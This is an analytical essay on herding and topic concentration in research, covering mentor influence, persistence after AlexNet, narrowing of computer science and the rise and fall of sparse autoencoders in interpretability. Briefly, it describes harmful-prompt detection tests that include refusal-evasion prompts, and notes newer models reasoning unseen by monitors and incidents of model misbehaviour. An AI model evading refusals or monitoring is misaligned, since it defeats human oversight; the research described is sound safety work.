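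In the first ten years of their careers, mentees earned about as much impact from their mentors' main topics as from the secondary ones, and the gap appeared later. Mentees who moved a moderate distance from their mentors' work had more long-term impact than those who stayed very close or moved very far. This resembles Yang and colleagues' finding about scientists who switch topics often but stay near their earlier work.

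If students cared mainly about citations over a whole career, most would do well to move some way from their supervisor's central topic. Those who stay may be copying, but they may also depend on the supervisor's equipment and grants, or need papers before their first contract ends. The comparison covers only people with long careers, so it leaves out any who moved away from their supervisor's topic early, failed and left research.

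### Copying or the same good news

Many laboratories may enter a topic at once because a new tool or dataset makes the work easier. Each could have chosen the topic without knowing about the others. This *common cause* is hard to distinguish from copying because both make neighbouring laboratories behave alike.

Suppose laboratories in half of all cities have heard about a useful new dataset. They each have a 30 percent chance of entering the topic it serves, compared with 5 percent for laboratories elsewhere, and every laboratory decides independently. A laboratory will then enter 26 percent of the time if a neighbour in the same city has entered, and 16 percent of the time if that neighbour has stayed out. An observer who didn't know about the dataset could easily mistake this difference for imitation.

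Timing can partly distinguish copying from independent responses to the same opportunity. If a dataset is released to everyone on the same day, laboratories that have no contact with each other should start working on it at about the same time, while copying has to spread from earlier entrants to laboratories that can see their work. But news of a dataset may also travel by word of mouth, so gradual spread doesn't prove that people are copying.

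Different choices by separate communities with the same evidence are a stronger sign of copying. Bikhchandani and colleagues give the example of tonsillectomy, which doctors performed on millions of children without controlled studies to support it. In England in 1938, some regions had half the national rate and others three times the national rate, and the only explanation anyone could find was a difference in medical opinion. A shared response to good evidence should not vary this much. Copying could produce such differences, but so could a few influential teachers in each region.

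The most direct test of copying is to make randomly selected options look popular and see whether more people then choose them. Because the selection is random, other causes of crowding, such as a new tool, can't explain the result. Chupilkin (2026), in *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, ran this test with AI agents in place of scientists. The agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, read the titles and abstracts of the 114 research articles that the *American Economic Review* published in 2025 and chose which ones to read in full. When Chupilkin gave randomly selected papers five fictitious earlier selections, later agents chose those papers 60 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for the others.

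In a separate experiment, Chupilkin compared five communities of agents that could see earlier choices with five that could not. When agents could not see earlier choices, 80 percent of a community's selections went to about 23 of the 114 papers, compared with about 13 when they could. The ranking of the papers was nearly the same in both conditions. So the agents' shared tastes produced considerable concentration on their own, and copying added to it.

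The result may not carry over to scientists choosing a topic, who commit years of work and have careers to think about. The agents had no jobs or reputations to protect, so reputational herding is an unlikely explanation for their behaviour. A cascade doesn't fit well either, because people in a cascade copy others who may know something they don't, and each agent's predecessors were copies of the same model that had read the same abstracts.

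## What following the trend earned in machine learning

Until 2012, most machine learning researchers thought deep neural networks, which pass data through many layers of simple computing units, were impractical. That year, a deep neural network called AlexNet did so well on a standard image-recognition test that the field began to reorganise around the method, now known as deep learning. Researchers who had built careers on older statistical methods had to decide whether to switch, and their papers are an unusually good record of what they gained from each choice.

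### Staying put after AlexNet

Bao, Lu and Li (2026), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed 5,359 researchers who had published between 2003 and 2012 at ICML or NeurIPS, the two leading machine learning conferences of the time. For each year up to 2022, they used software to measure how similar the titles and abstracts of each researcher's new papers were to those of the researcher's earlier ones, as Qian and colleagues did with grant proposals. To keep a large body of old work from distorting the comparison, they repeatedly drew equal-sized samples of old and new papers and averaged the results.

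The resulting *persistence* score runs from 0 to 100 and averages about 41. It compares a researcher's work with their own past work, not with the field's. Someone who applies a neural network to a problem they used to study with other methods gets a lower score, even if thousands of others are doing the same.

The team ranked each paper by citations against papers from the same conference and year, then averaged each researcher's ranks. They compared researchers with themselves in other years and adjusted for their recent record and their co-authors. Before 2013, persistence made no detectable difference to citation rank. From 2013 on, a persistence score 10 points higher went with a citation rank about 1.8 percentile points lower, but with about 0.28 more papers a year.

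The table shows how the trade-off looked after the shift, compared with researchers who scored 30–40.

| Persistence score | Average citation rank | Papers per year | Papers × rank (on a 0–1 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30 | 1.4 points higher | 0.09 fewer | 0.02 lower |
| 50–60 | 3.0 points lower | 0.54 more | 0.22 higher |
| 70–80 | 6.9 points lower | 1.81 more | 0.72 higher |

After 2013, researchers who stayed with their established work published more papers than those who followed the trend, but earned fewer citations per paper. If citations simply favoured established questions, they should have earned more per paper. An employer who counted publications would therefore have given them a stronger reason to stay than one who looked at citations per paper.

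Either choice could earn more total citations, which matters to an employer who adds them up. Persistence scores higher in the last column, but that column adds up percentile ranks. A paper at the 99th percentile counts for only twice as much as one at the 50th, though it may have fifty times as many citations.

The size of the gain in output is also uncertain. A one-standard-deviation increase in persistence was associated with about 0.4 more papers a year on the main measure, but only 0.08 more on a measure based on topics. The citation penalty was much more stable, at 2.3 to 2.7 percentile points.

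Foster and colleagues found a similar result in biomedical chemistry, where rarer strategies earned more citations per published paper. But researchers can move away from their own past work without doing risky research. Taking up deep learning in 2018, for example, may have been a big change for the researcher but a cautious choice by the standards of the field.

### How much of the reward came from the topic

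A researcher who keeps working on a declining topic will lose readers as others leave, even if persistence itself does no harm. Bao and colleagues sorted the papers into 30 topics to separate the effect of persistence from the effect of a topic's decline. They also added papers from ICLR, a conference that deep learning researchers founded in 2013. In this larger set, each extra point of persistence was associated with a citation rank 0.154 percentile points lower.

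Working on topics whose share of conference papers was rising brought a separate gain, with a coefficient of +0.67. This coefficient isn't comparable in size to the persistence penalty because the two are in different units. Controlling for rising topics hardly changed the penalty, which became 0.152. When the team ranked papers only against others on the same topic in the same year, the penalty fell to 0.124, so topic popularity explains about a fifth of it.

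The remaining four-fifths may still include a reward for following the trend, because 30 topics is a coarse division of machine learning. If one topic covered all of image recognition, it would include both neural networks and the methods they replaced. Researchers who switched to neural networks could then outrank those who hadn't, even though neither group had changed topic.

Other checks gave weaker results. The penalty was close to zero from 2013 to 2015, so a researcher coming up for promotion in 2015 would have seen little sign of it. It then grew slowly, and 2022 is the only year in which it is clearly distinguishable from zero on its own. The team also matched 926 persistent researchers with less persistent ones who had looked similar before 2013. The persistent group published 0.84 more papers a year, but their citation rank was only about one percentile point lower, a difference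 that could easily be chance.

Researchers who disappeared from the conferences are a more serious problem. The number of cohort members publishing there fell from 1,398 in 2012 to 588 in 2015. The penalty would be slightly larger if those who left had kept their earlier citation ranks, and it would vanish if all of them had fallen to zero. Bao and colleagues consider the second assumption extreme and show that persistence before 2013 did not predict who left. But we can't tell from this how many people tried to switch to deep learning after 2013, failed to get a paper accepted and dropped out of the data.

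The persistence score and the citation rank also describe the same papers. Researchers may have departed from their usual work mainly when they had an unusually good idea, in which case a forced departure would have earned fewer citations than the ones they chose. Bao and colleagues do not claim to show a causal effect.

Many researchers stayed close to their earlier work regardless of the reward. About 60 percent of the yearly scores after 2012 fell between 25 and 50. Researchers who had published a lot or worked in long-standing teams tended to stay closest. They may have been slow to see the change, or may have had the most output to lose.

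### Why moving usually costs citations

In science as a whole, papers tend to have less impact the further researchers move from their earlier work. Hill and colleagues (2025) called this the *pivot penalty*.

According to *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026), people who apply for a PhD in a new discipline face a similar penalty in admissions. Having a referee who publishes in that discipline seems to remove about three-quarters of it. Applicants have little reputation to lose, so the penalty can't come only from giving up an established position. Applicants from other disciplines who enrolled were less likely to graduate than other students, and no more likely to produce exceptionally cited work.

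These findings are compatible with the machine learning results if moving to a new topic lowers a paper's citations but some topics add more than the move takes away. Suppose that any large move lowers a paper's citation rank by 5 percentile points, but that deep learning adds 9, for a net gain of 4. If one move in ten is into deep learning and the rest are to ordinary topics, the average move still loses 4.1 points. A study of all moves would then find a penalty, even though a study of machine learning after AlexNet would find a reward.

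The moves also differ in size. Switching between machine learning methods is a short move compared with the range of all science, and Yang and colleagues found that frequent, short moves tend to do well. Even within machine learning, though, researchers who moved further published fewer papers at the two conferences.

### Signs of a narrower field

Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, studied how computer science as a whole changed, using 7.2 million papers from 1990 to 2025. They picked the ten most distinctive keywords in each abstract and counted how many papers shared each keyword in a given year. From these counts they calculated the *Gini coefficient*, a measure of inequality that is 0 if all keywords are equally common and approaches 1 if a few account for nearly all occurrences.

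The coefficient stayed near 0.26 for decades. It began to climb in 2017, the year the Transformer network design behind today's language models was introduced, and reached 0.33 within eight years. Over the same period, AI's share of computer science papers rose from 40 percent to more than 55 percent. Citations also became more unequal, as their Gini coefficient rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69.

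Researchers also moved into AI from other parts of computer science. Lu and colleagues labelled each person in each year as working mainly in AI, systems or theory. Of the 918,862 changes of label they found, 53.81 percent were moves into AI.

That figure covers all 36 years, not just the recent boom. It is less dramatic than it sounds, partly because anyone leaving systems or theory had only one alternative to AI. The other 46 percent of switches also include people leaving AI. AI's net gain was somewhere between about 70,000 switches, if all of those were departures from AI, and its 494,000 arrivals.

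Some of the switches may not be real changes of topic. The AI category is broad enough to include fuzzy logic and QR codes. A researcher who publishes one paper a year on cameras in sensor networks could appear to switch between AI and systems while working on the same topic throughout.

Lu and colleagues describe the typical researcher who moved into AI as mid-career and moderately established. Researchers were most likely to move at the 82nd percentile of earlier publication output and at an "age" of 31.8. But the study defines age as years since first publication, so the peak would come near the end of most careers. It also found that researchers were less likely to move if they had spent a long time in their field or were publishing a lot that year, and more likely to move after a gap in publishing.

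### Can nouns show that a field is running out of ideas?

Lu and colleagues argue that each breakthrough uses up its ideas faster than the last. They treat each noun in a title or abstract as an idea. A noun counts once it appears in at least ten papers one year and again the next, and it "dies" after failing that test three years in a row. The share of new nouns rose sharply around AlexNet and again around the Transformer, and fell after each. The number of active nouns grew and then flattened or dipped, with a larger dip after the Transformer.

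New nouns are a poor measure of new ideas. The Transformer's central mechanism is called "attention", which was already a long-established word, so it would not have registered as a new idea. A new product name would register if ten papers mentioned it two years running. Using phrases instead of single nouns produced similar results, which gives the findings some support, but phrases can also come into fashion without any new idea behind them.

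The evidence that ideas are running out faster depends on a six-parameter curve that Lu and colleagues fitted separately to each period. The period between AlexNet and the Transformer has only about six yearly values. A curve that flexible could closely fit almost any six values, so the point where it turns down carries little information.

The claim about the period since 2022 is even weaker. The curve for the number of active nouns has begun to bend downward, but the team says it is too early for a definite conclusion. The database snapshot dates from December 2025, so it may also be missing papers from that year.

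The data don't separate the effect of a breakthrough from other changes in the same years, such as corporate hiring and the growth of conferences. Three breakthroughs in one field are also very few to generalise from. Lu and colleagues did find a similar rise and fall of new nouns in structural biology after improvements in cryo-electron microscopy, a method of imaging molecules, and a smaller one after AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. This makes it more likely that new terms come in waves, but does not show that one wave leaves less material for the next.

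### When prolific authors do more of the reviewing

Reviewers might also narrow a field. Several large conferences now ask people who submit more papers to review more, so that reviewing keeps up with submissions. Lu and colleagues simulated this rule with 100 scientists. Five prolific scientists with similar tastes each submit about 20 papers a round, and the other 95 submit about two each. Three reviewers score each paper, and the top quarter are accepted.

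The five prolific scientists make up 5 percent of the available reviewers if reviewing duty doesn't depend on submissions, but about a third if it depends on them strongly, before any matching of reviewers to topics. In the second case, the accepted papers cluster more tightly around the five scientists' tastes.

The simulation's settings make this result hard to avoid. A paper loses 7.5 times as much for being far from a reviewer's taste as for being equally far from its author's expertise. If reviewers cared more about quality, or if the prolific scientists disagreed with one another, the rule might narrow the field much less. Lu and colleagues use the model to illustrate that the effect can happen, not to predict it. They didn't try to estimate the effect at real conferences, because the rule is recent and coincided with the boom in language models.

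### Why measures of concentration disagree

Another measure of concentration is how much two randomly chosen papers have in common. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this using the full texts of about 440,000 computer science papers from 2015 to 2025. They compared the scientific terms in each pair on a scale from 0 (complete overlap) to 1 (no overlap). The average is always close to 1 because two random papers share very few terms.

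In computer science the average fell almost in a straight line from 2015, by about 0.0019 a year until 2022 and then slightly more slowly, by 0.0011 a year. It hardly changed in mathematics and physics. Computer science was therefore already narrowing well before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the narrowing to researchers concentrating on deep learning and generative AI.

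Part of the decline may reflect changes in how people write papers. The share of computer science papers with a section on experiments rose from 31 to 59 percent. In biomedicine, Bekkerman and colleagues traced most of an apparent loss of diversity to standard passages such as licensing statements.

Du, Huang and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Paper Espresso*, that AI research is broadening. They studied 13,388 papers picked out between May 2023 and April 2026 by users of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A language model gave each paper about three topic labels, and the team calculated the *entropy* of the labels, which is high when papers are spread evenly over many topics. The entropy stayed around 7.9 bits, the same as for about 240 equally common topics.

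These are only 2 to 3 percent of the papers on the preprint server the team sampled, and users may have favoured variety. The language model could also invent labels, so "VLMs" and "vision-language models" count as two topics. When the team merged such labels, the five largest topics covered 56 percent of the papers. The monthly number of papers also more than tripled at its peak, and a larger sample tends to contain more rare labels. Entropy could therefore stay flat even if the field were narrowing somewhat.

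But the measures could disagree even with perfect data. Suppose a field grows from 100 papers to 200, and every specific topic has exactly ten papers.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on neural networks | 40, on 4 topics | 120, on 12 topics |
| Other papers | 60, on 6 topics | 80, on 8 topics |
| Share on neural networks | 40% | 60% |
| Chance that two random papers are both on neural networks | 16% | 36% |
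| Entropy of specific topics | 3.3 bits | 4.3 bits |

The field has become more concentrated on one method, but people use that method in more varied ways. A measure of shared vocabulary would probably show narrowing, while a count of specific topics shows broadening. Something similar may have happened in machine learning, where language models became a broad subject with many subtopics.

The studies also start at different times. Du and colleagues have no data from before 2023, so they could not have seen the change that Lu and colleagues date to 2017. The level could have fallen a lot before 2023 and been stable since.

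| Study | What it measures | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Inequality among keywords | 1990–2025 | More concentrated from 2017 |
| Bekkerman and colleagues | Overlap between random pairs of papers | 2015–2025 | Steadily more overlap, slightly slower after 2022 |
| Du and colleagues | Entropy of free-form topic labels | 2023–2026 | Roughly stable |

The evidence that computer science has concentrated on AI is fairly strong, since AI's share of papers has risen and papers overlap more with one another. These trends can't show whether the field is crowded, because they don't measure what another paper would add.

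Du and colleagues found that large language models were the most common topic, but that several niche topics got far more user votes per paper. Papers with the most unusual combinations of topics received about twice as many votes as conventional ones. These votes are quick reactions from an online community and may not predict citations.

### Scientists who use AI in other fields

Adopting AI also seems to earn researchers outside computer science more citations. Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences for their 2026 study, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*. Researchers who used AI received 4.84 times as many citations a year as those who didn't. They also published 3.02 times as many papers, so their citations per paper were only about 1.6 times as high.

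The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists who had been in similar positions early in their careers, which makes it less likely that AI simply attracted people who were already successful. But ambitious or well-funded researchers may still have been quicker to adopt AI, and Hao and colleagues say they can't fully establish cause and effect.

They also found that papers using AI collectively covered a narrower range of topics. They sampled papers that did and did not use AI, placed them in an abstract space according to their content, and measured how far each sample extended from its centre. This distance was typically 4.63 percent smaller for AI papers. The difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70 percent of their subfields.

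The 4.63 percent figure is the difference in topic coverage between AI papers and other papers, not a fall in the number of topics that scientists study. AI papers were only 0.75 percent of the total, and papers that use any one method, such as electron microscopy, might well cover less ground than papers that use all the others. Science as a whole would narrow only if AI drew people away from topics that nobody else then took up.

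Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, also found, with a different method, that works using AI were concentrated in fewer topics and received more citations. They used a language model to identify, from the abstracts of about 227 million works, those that used AI to collect or analyse data. Outside computer science and some other physical sciences and engineering fields, journals retracted these works more often, so the extra citations don't necessarily reflect better research.

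Hao and colleagues think data availability is a major reason for the concentration. AI is easiest to use where data is plentiful, and researchers tend to have more data on subjects that others have already studied. A topic's popularity and funding were almost unrelated to how much researchers used AI on it. This counts against the idea that scientists used AI mainly to chase fashionable topics, although the citations may still have encouraged them to use AI.

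An AI tool that supplies missing data could have the opposite effect. In July 2021, AlphaFold suddenly gave researchers predicted structures for hundreds of thousands of proteins. Many of these proteins had no known structure before then, because finding one took long and expensive experiments. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) compared later research on proteins that had lacked a structure with research on those that already had one. Basic research on the first group rose by 15 to 40 percent relative to the second.

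This is better evidence of cause and effect than comparing scientists who use AI with those who don't, because the predictions arrived suddenly and made more difference for some proteins than for others. It also suggests that researchers had avoided less-studied proteins partly because the work was difficult, and that many were willing to study them once it became easier, without any change in how their employers counted citations.

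Drug developers tend to return to proteins from earlier trials. Hill and Stein found no sign that early-stage development had shifted towards the newly accessible proteins, although it still may.

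## The rush into sparse autoencoders after 2023

Interpretability research had a smaller boom in 2023 and 2024, when many researchers took up sparse autoencoders. In March 2025, about eighteen months after the first results on language models, a leading team announced that it was turning to other work. Several participants have publicly explained why they joined, stayed or left, which we can't learn from paper counts.

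### What a sparse autoencoder does

As a language model reads a text, each of its layers turns every word into a long list of numbers, called an *activation*. Researchers want to know which concepts an activation contains. They can't simply look at individual neurons, the units that produce the numbers, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. One explanation is the *superposition hypothesis*, according to which a model represents each concept as a direction in the space of activations and uses more directions than the space has dimensions. This is possible because only a few concepts matter for any one piece of text.

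A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover those directions. It learns a dictionary of them, usually with many times more entries than the activation has numbers. Given an activation x, the SAE chooses an amount of each entry to use. Most of these amounts, which together form the list z, are zero. The SAE then adds up the entries in those amounts to make a reconstruction, x̂. Training adjusts the network to minimise

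loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is a sparsity penalty, the sum of the amounts in z multiplied by λ, which sets how much sparsity matters. SAEs are the main form of *dictionary learning* in interpretability.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, (3, 4), and the dictionary has three entries: A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can reconstruct the activation perfectly with 3 of A and 4 of B, or with 5 of C. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the single entry. The loss would be slightly lower still with 4.95 of C, because the penalty falls by more than the error rises. Some later designs avoid this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the largest amounts.

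A researcher finds out what entry C means by looking at the texts that activate it. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an entry that responds to mentions of the Byzantine Empire in English, French and Spanish. Real dictionaries have too many entries to label by hand, so researchers usually ask a language model to describe what the activating texts have in common. They then score the description by how well it predicts which other texts activate the entry.

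### From two papers to a hot topic

Sparse autoencoders build on sparse coding, which neuroscientists used in the 1990s to explain how the visual cortex responds to images. In 2023 two teams applied the idea to language models. One was at Anthropic, led by Trenton Bricken, and the other published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023). They found features with simple meanings, such as Arabic text or citations in scientific papers.

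Larger laboratories soon scaled the method up. In May 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic also briefly offered the public "Golden Gate Claude", a chatbot that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge because researchers had amplified the SAE feature for it. In June Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to GPT-4, and on 31 July Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models.

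No one seems to have published yearly figures for the number of SAE papers or their share of interpretability research. A simple keyword search for "sparse autoencoder" wouldn't give a reliable count, because it would pick up earlier work on images and miss papers that use related terms, such as "dictionary learning" or "transcoder".

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) lists eight SAE designs with their release dates. The first is from October 2023, and six of the other seven came out between 26 April and 31 July 2024. The paper's introduction also cites more than a dozen follow-up papers from 2024 alone. In a blog post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels call SAEs "the hot topic" of the previous year and a half. These sources show that SAEs were fashionable, but not how much of the field they occupied. A self-described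 outsider commenting on an AI safety forum had the impression that they made up half of mechanistic interpretability in early 2025.

### Google DeepMind's test

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported on whether SAEs help with the practical task of detecting harmful requests to a chatbot. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to make models transparent, they should already let researchers do something that simpler tools can't.

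The simpler tool, a *linear probe*, multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and classifies a prompt as harmful if the total is high enough. Researchers set the weights using labelled examples. An SAE probe does the same with the amounts of a few dictionary entries. The team expected the SAE probe to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental features of its training examples.

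They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets. Some harmful prompts contained text designed to get around the model's refusals. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as a request to repeat an alarming sentence in capital letters. The test prompts used tricks that had not appeared in training. The team scored each probe by its *AUROC*, which is the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing would score 0.5.

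The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A probe using a single SAE entry couldn't fit the training prompts. A probe using about 20 entries fit them and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar set. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Part of the problem was that the SAEs lost information. When the team trained a linear probe on the SAEs' reconstructions instead of the original activations, the probe's score fell by 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

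SAEs did help the team prepare the data. One entry that seemed to respond to question marks led the team to notice that only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting questions. The team removed such differences before the comparison. The cleanup probably helped the linear probe too, so the results somewhat understate how useful SAEs were.

Smith and colleagues decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority, and speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested" in it. Besides their own test, they cited other teams' poor results on other tasks. They also thought that if SAEs were a major advance, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they beat simpler methods.

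This is a rare case of insiders saying that their own topic is crowded. They had put a lot of work into SAEs, so they had some reason not to say it. But they didn't estimate how much another researcher would contribute by working on SAEs rather than on other topics, and they may have overreacted to a recent disappointment.

Sam Marks, whose research uses SAEs to trace how models produce their outputs, objected that the test wasn't really about SAEs. If harmful intent depends on many concepts at once, a probe limited to a few dictionary entries could do badly even if the dictionary were perfect. Smith and colleagues had also become unsure whether an ideal SAE should win. One of the team replied to Marks that a narrow loss would have been acceptable, but such a large gap suggested the SAEs hadn't found the right concepts.

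### Stronger baselines and random networks

Kantamneni and colleagues compared sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes with ordinary probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had run on the front page. They expected SAEs to help most when the training data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, or when the test examples were unfamiliar. SAE probes gave no consistent advantage in any of these conditions.

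The apparent advantage of SAE probes depended heavily on the methods they were compared with. When probes could use only the activation at the last word of a prompt, SAE probes won 2.2 percent of the time. On 60 of the tasks, SAE probes that could use the whole prompt won 19.6 percent of the time, but this fell to 8.7 percent when the ordinary probes also had a good way to use the whole prompt. Kantamneni and Engels write that they "really wanted SAEs to win", but that promising results repeatedly disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong alternative.

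They also investigated why SAE probes performed poorly on unfamiliar data. One dictionary entry scored a nearly perfect 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English sentences, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the sentences into French. It apparently responded to the English phrase rather than the concept.

Kantamneni and colleagues found that newer SAE designs were only slightly better for probing than older ones, and the difference could easily have been due to chance. This is the closest thing to a measurement of what the later work added, but it covers only probing. Smith and colleagues credit the December 2024 Matryoshka design with substantial progress on some known flaws.

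Progress may have been lacking partly because researchers were improving the wrong numbers. They usually judged a new design by how well it reconstructed activations with a given number of entries, or by how easily a language model could describe the entries. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs and compared how easy their entries were to describe with how well those entries could steer a model's output. The rank correlation was about 0.3, which means that the more interpretable of two randomly chosen SAEs is also better for steering about 65 percent of the time. The relationship disappeared when they considered only the entries that steered best.

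In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of them with random parameters. A random network has learned nothing, so an SAE can't find learned concepts in it. Yet the automated interpretability scores were often similar, especially for the larger models.

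The dictionaries themselves differed. Entries from random networks tended to respond to a single word, such as "papers" or "small", which is easy to describe. Entries from trained networks responded to a wider range of words in later layers, as expected of abstract concepts. So the result counts against the scores more than against SAEs. The original title said that SAEs "can interpret randomly initialized transformers". The new title is about the metrics and fits the evidence better.

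*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used real language models but fixed parts of the SAE at random values.

| Measure | SAEs with random parts | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Ease of description | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few entries | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing specific facts | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These SAEs were not entirely random, since one version allowed each dictionary direction to move up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point, which leaves a lot of room to learn in a space with thousands of dimensions. But the team also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, so they could check how many of them an SAE found. In the more realistic of two settings, three of the four SAE designs they tried found only 7 to 9 percent of the directions, and the fourth found 43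 percent. All four accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the activations, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the right concepts.

These measures made it easier to publish. A newcomer in mid-2024 could get a result by modifying the training method and showing better reconstruction, without knowing whether the dictionary entries matched anything in the model. Researchers who join a fashionable topic late can still find conservative projects like this. Failures were less visible. When Kantamneni and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of only two other papers reporting that SAEs had failed to help with a practical task.

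### The case for continuing

Peng and colleagues argue that the negative results come from using SAEs for the wrong job. In the DeepMind test, researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect. A linear probe has an advantage there because it can use the full activation, while the SAE discards some of the information. SAEs should be more useful when researchers don't know which concepts they are looking for, because an SAE can list candidates and a linear probe can't. For example, researchers could use an SAE to look for concepts in headlines that predict how many people will click.

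This explains most of the pattern, but simpler methods can also compete with SAEs on discovery tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE entries to find a flaw in a dataset meant to distinguish human from AI writing, which was that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. They then found the same flaw with an ordinary probe. Marks mentions an exercise in which researchers looked for a hidden problem in a model, and searching its training data by meaning worked well. SAEs may still save time. Kantamneni and Engels found that existing SAE tools made it considerably easier to find such flaws, and they expect their alternative method to miss flaws that an SAE would reveal.

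Garriga-Alonso, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, thinks the retreat from SAEs is an overcorrection. He concedes that they account for only about 80 percent of the variation in activations and didn't help in his own research. But he considers them the best attempt so far at separating the concepts a language model uses, and sees many untried ways to improve them. He takes the results on random networks mainly as a sign that the automated descriptions are still poor.

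He also points to *circuit tracing*, a method for explaining how a model arrives at a particular output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, describe two steps, first finding the concepts that a model uses and then working out how they interact. The first step relies on SAEs and closely related methods. Anthropic used this approach to study, for instance, which concepts a model represents when it adds two numbers or has just written the first line of a poem.

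An imperfect SAE can still be useful here. Marks's method keeps whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct as a separate part of the circuit. If that part strongly influences the output, researchers know that the dictionary is missing something important. Probing experiments have no bearing on whether this works, so they can't settle whether SAEs deserve further research.

### Newer methods and nearer problems

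Researchers originally turned to SAEs because individual neurons seemed too hard to interpret, but this now looks less certain. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the neurons in a model's multilayer perceptrons describe its behaviour as sparsely as SAEs do. They used these neurons to trace circuits directly, and concluded that some neuron-based descriptions can be interpreted. If that holds generally, researchers may not need a learned dictionary for some purposes.

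The large laboratories have also changed their goals. In December 2025, the Google DeepMind team said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that matter more directly for making advanced AI go well. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. The team had focused mainly on breaking models down into interpretable components to understand them fully, but now puts more effort into work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

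Anthropic could reasonably have moved on from SAEs even if they had met its expectations. Lindsey gives several reasons for the change that are unrelated to SAEs. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor from the outside, and recent incidents have created a need to find out why models misbehaved.

### Why so many researchers joined

SAEs were a reasonable bet at first. They offered a way to list a model's concepts without knowing them in advance, the first ones found recognisable concepts, and the method then worked on much larger models. Marks came to think that many people saw SAEs as a step towards "enumerative safety", which depends on an exhaustive and accurate account of what a model is computing. A small chance of getting such an account could justify a lot of work.

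However, this better explains why people tried SAEs than why so many tried variations on them. Most SAE designs assume that models store concepts as directions, so they could all fail if that assumption is wrong. Garriga-Alonso suggests that SAEs might work once researchers find a better theory of how concepts are stored. The group led by Lee Sharkey, who had co-authored one of the two founding papers, gave up on SAEs for theoretical reasons and began decomposing models' weights instead.

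Shared tools also made the topic attractive. Korznikov and colleagues could train an SAE for a small language model in about 12 hours on one graphics processor. Other researchers could download Gemma Scope instead of training their own, or browse labelled entries on the website Neuronpedia. As with the new dataset in the earlier example, many people might have entered for this reason without copying one another. But of the six designs of spring and summer 2024, five came out before Gemma Scope and the sixth on the same day, so its release can't have caused that burst, though it may well have kept people on the topic afterwards. Tools continued to appear after the DeepMind team had moved on, including *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), a free library that brings together software for finding circuits.

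There is better evidence for the influence of a few mentors and laboratories. Garriga-Alonso attributes much of the popularity of SAEs to the charisma of Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and to the number of young people he was mentoring. The list of eight designs fits this account, since Nanda is an author of four of them and Anthropic and OpenAI produced another three. Nanda was also prominent in the retreat from SAEs, as an author of both the DeepMind report and the critical study that Kantamneni and Engels did as part of his group of MATS fellows.

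This resembles the model in which a famous laboratory chooses first and everyone else defers to it, except that here the leaders also published their doubts. But the list probably over-represents prominent groups because it covers only well-known designs, and some fellows may have chosen Nanda as a mentor because they already wanted to work on SAEs.

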